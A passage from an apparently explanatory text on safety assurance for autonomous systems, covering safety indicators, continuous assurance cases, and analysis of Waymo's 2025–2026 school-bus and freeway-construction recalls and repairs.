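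The simple controller often uses the same sensors as the learned one, so switching to it doesn't help when those sensors miss an obstacle. It also protects only the properties its designers specified. If the monitor switches to the simple controller only to prevent collisions, it will let a car break a traffic law as long as the road ahead is clear.

### Indicators and assurance cases

Some problems appear only across a fleet or over several months, and the operator needs a way to decide when they undermine the approval. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for this. Each indicator has a measurement and a threshold, and is tied to a particular claim in the assurance case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. Total distance flown is not such an indicator, because no value of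 it would contradict a safety claim.

The choice of indicator affects how many accidents happen before the operator notices a problem. One claim in the drone's assurance case is that a robot is underneath in no more than 2% of lost links. Measuring that share directly in service would mean counting collisions, because the drone lands on the robot. If the robots moved back to the weak-signal spots and the share rose to 10%, the drone would hit about six robots in a week. A better indicator is how often the camera detects a robot waiting in one of those spots as the drone flies past with a working link. The operator could notice the change on the first day, probably before any collision.

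When an indicator crosses its threshold, somebody has to find every part of the assurance case that depended on the claim. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that describes this maintenance as largely manual, costly and prone to error. The paper proposes automating part of it with machine-readable labels. These would link each claim to the model and results that support it, the monitor that checks it in service, and an estimate of the cost of producing new evidence.

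In their design, a monitor's alert reopens the claim linked to it. Other monitors keep a confidence score for each claim and reopen it if the score falls below a set level, such as 0.95. After a software update or a persistent alert, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, starting with those that matter most for safety and taking cost into account. Software would rerun the checks that take little effort, and people would handle the difficult ones.

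Their example is a wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage building and measures radiation. Above one radiation threshold it slows down, and above a higher one it stops and waits for someone to fetch it. In both modes it ignores commands from its operator, so that nobody can override the protection by mistake. If the battery runs low, it ends the mission.

Abeywickrama and colleagues carried out only the design stage. They modelled the scenario in one tool that checks the robot's logic and another, PRISM, that calculates probabilities. They also built software that rewrites the relevant part of the assurance case whenever the requirements or results in PRISM change. Engineers still have to link the results of the logic checks by hand. The monitors, the reopened claims and the handling of updates are proposals, and the robot's mission is an illustration.

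The work therefore shows that software can keep part of an assurance case consistent with a changing model, but it provides no evidence yet that the system would detect a real failure in service. If the model omits a hazard, the updated argument will omit it too.

### Waymo and the school buses

A series of incidents with Waymo's robotaxis shows how hard it is to find and repair a fault in a system that is already in service. American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped until the signals end.

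Waymo released new driving software on 20 August 2025, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature became a problem when the new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

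On 22 September in Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. A media report of this led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and that there had probably been other such incidents.

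Waymo's monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus on 22 September and then went past it. The company later identified this as the first known case of the fault. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a repair ahead of the normal release schedule. The cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November, the last of them eight weeks after the first known case.

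Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had been collecting its own evidence. On 5 November Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 times a week. In one case a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, but the district's head of transport said Waymo "disagreed".

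News reports differ on how many of the 19 violations came after the repair. The district wrote that five came after 5 November, so at least 14 came before the repair was complete. It didn't say how many of the five came after 17 November, when the last cars received the new software. In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. The two counts are hard to compare because the district counted every violation in one city and Waymo counted citations for one fault.

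On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at school times and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall brought no new repair, because all the vehicles had received the software fix by 17 November.

In early December the district gave Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test, and Waymo brought two cars. The district's head of transport told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" afterwards (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January 2026 the district's total had reached 24 violations.

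In one of these incidents, at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, a car with no passengers was travelling towards a school bus that had stopped on the other side of a wide street. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account published in March by the US transport accident investigator, the car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The car asked a remote worker for Waymo in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The account does not give a probable cause.

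In early March, Waymo said it was working with the district on tests with school buses to better understand the lighting patterns of stop arms, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

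### Judging whether the repair worked

The NHTSA query is a set of questions, and the regulator has not concluded that the repair failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Without dates and a total, readers can infer little from "most" about the rate of violations. The period after the repair is also much longer than the eight weeks before it, so most incidents could have come afterwards even if the rate had fallen. But the later incidents show that the repair did not end the problem.

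The early figures from Austin could not settle the question either. The district's total rose by five between 20 November and mid-January, a period with about five weeks of school. The earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced a rise of seven or eight on average. Even if nothing had improved, a rise of five or fewer would happen about a quarter of the time.

A long period without citations is better evidence. If the rate were still 1.5 a week, two school weeks in a row would pass without a violation only 5% of the time. Several months without one would be very unlikely, even allowing for the summer holidays. This supports Waymo's claim of a large improvement, provided the buses' cameras and the issuing of citations worked as before. However, the figure comes from Waymo, and violations that no camera records don't lead to citations.

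Human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses. The Austin district records a little over 7,000 violations a year, nearly all of them by people. Human drivers far outnumber robotaxis, so a fair safety comparison also needs the number of stopped buses that each group encounters. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus.

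### Outside observers, staged tests and remote workers

Waymo's monitoring found the fault, and its engineers traced the cause within weeks. But journalists prompted the federal investigation, and most of what is publicly known about Austin comes from cameras on the school buses. The district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses to catch human drivers, and they were useful here because they were independent of the cars. If a car's software wrongly treats a bus as inactive, a monitor that uses the same information may miss the error, but a camera on the bus still records the car going past. An operator should therefore look for evidence that its own system didn't produce, such as complaints, citations and footage from other people's cameras.

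The parking-lot test could check whether the cars recognised different makes of bus and their lights. It was poorly suited to finding the failure of 12 January, which happened in morning traffic on a street with four through lanes, with other drivers ignoring the bus and a remote worker answering a question during an ordinary shift. The test was also short. If a car wrongly passes 1 bus in 100, a test with 50 encounters has a 61% chance of showing no failures. A better staged test would include other vehicles passing the bus, and remote workers who don't know it is a test. Even then, the company would need many encounters in service to measure the failure rate.

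The remote worker's answer was part of how the car decided to move. A model of only the car, the bus and the street would have left out a step that led to the violation. In its information request, NHTSA defined the system more broadly, to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the driving, and asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that a robotaxi asks for help at 1 stopped bus in 10, and the remote workers wrongly answer "No" 1 time in 50. The car will pass 1 bus in 500 illegally, even if its own software never makes a mistake. A fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a week would commit two violations a week, and repairing the driving software alone would not remove them.

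Engineers can model a remote worker like a sensor, with an error rate and a delay, and measure both from past questions. They can also design the system to limit the harm of a wrong answer. For example, the car could stay where it is if its cameras detect flashing red lights, whatever the worker replies. It could also ask two people, but this helps less than it seems to because both see the same video and may make the same mistake.

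The public documents don't show what Waymo's internal models contained, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers had considered a wrong answer from a remote worker. They do show that the November repair changed how the car weighed blocking a bus against waiting for it, while the January failure happened after the car had stopped, asked a question and received a wrong answer. An operator who assumes every new violation means the last repair failed may look for the cause in the wrong place.

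### Restricting use during a repair

Waymo kept driving at school times while it worked on the school-bus fault, but for two later problems it narrowed the approved use first. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars detected floodwater on a 40-mile-per-hour road and slowed down but did not stop. The same day, the company excluded times and places where its cars were likely to meet a flooded fast road, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the recall in May.

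The other problem was freeway construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events and filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June. It began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

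Even after the repair, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, effective 11 November, citing repeated entries into construction zones despite the earlier corrections, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then paused its freeway driving in the rest of the country. Later that month it filed two more recalls, according to The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which a remedy was still in development, and the other concerned junctions where people direct traffic by hand.

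A restriction is useful because it works before anyone understands the fault. It is easiest to apply when the system can reliably detect whether it is in the excluded context. A robotaxi can find freeways on its map, but avoiding flooded roads requires good information about the weather. For the school-bus problem, it would have been easy to restrict the cars by time of day, as the district asked, but this would have taken them off the road for more than eight hours every school day.

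Deciding when to lift a restriction is harder. The 16 freeway events in these reports fell on only four dates, and seven cars made the same mistake on a single day. Cars that run the same software and meet the same confusing cones tend to fail together, so an operator who counts every car that passes a closure correctly as a separate success will overestimate the evidence that a repair works. Ten cars passing ten different closures provide better evidence about the next closure than a hundred cars passing one well-marked closure. Because failures tend to be shared, an alert from the first car to enter a closure can also help the operator protect the rest of the fleet by keeping it away from that stretch of road.
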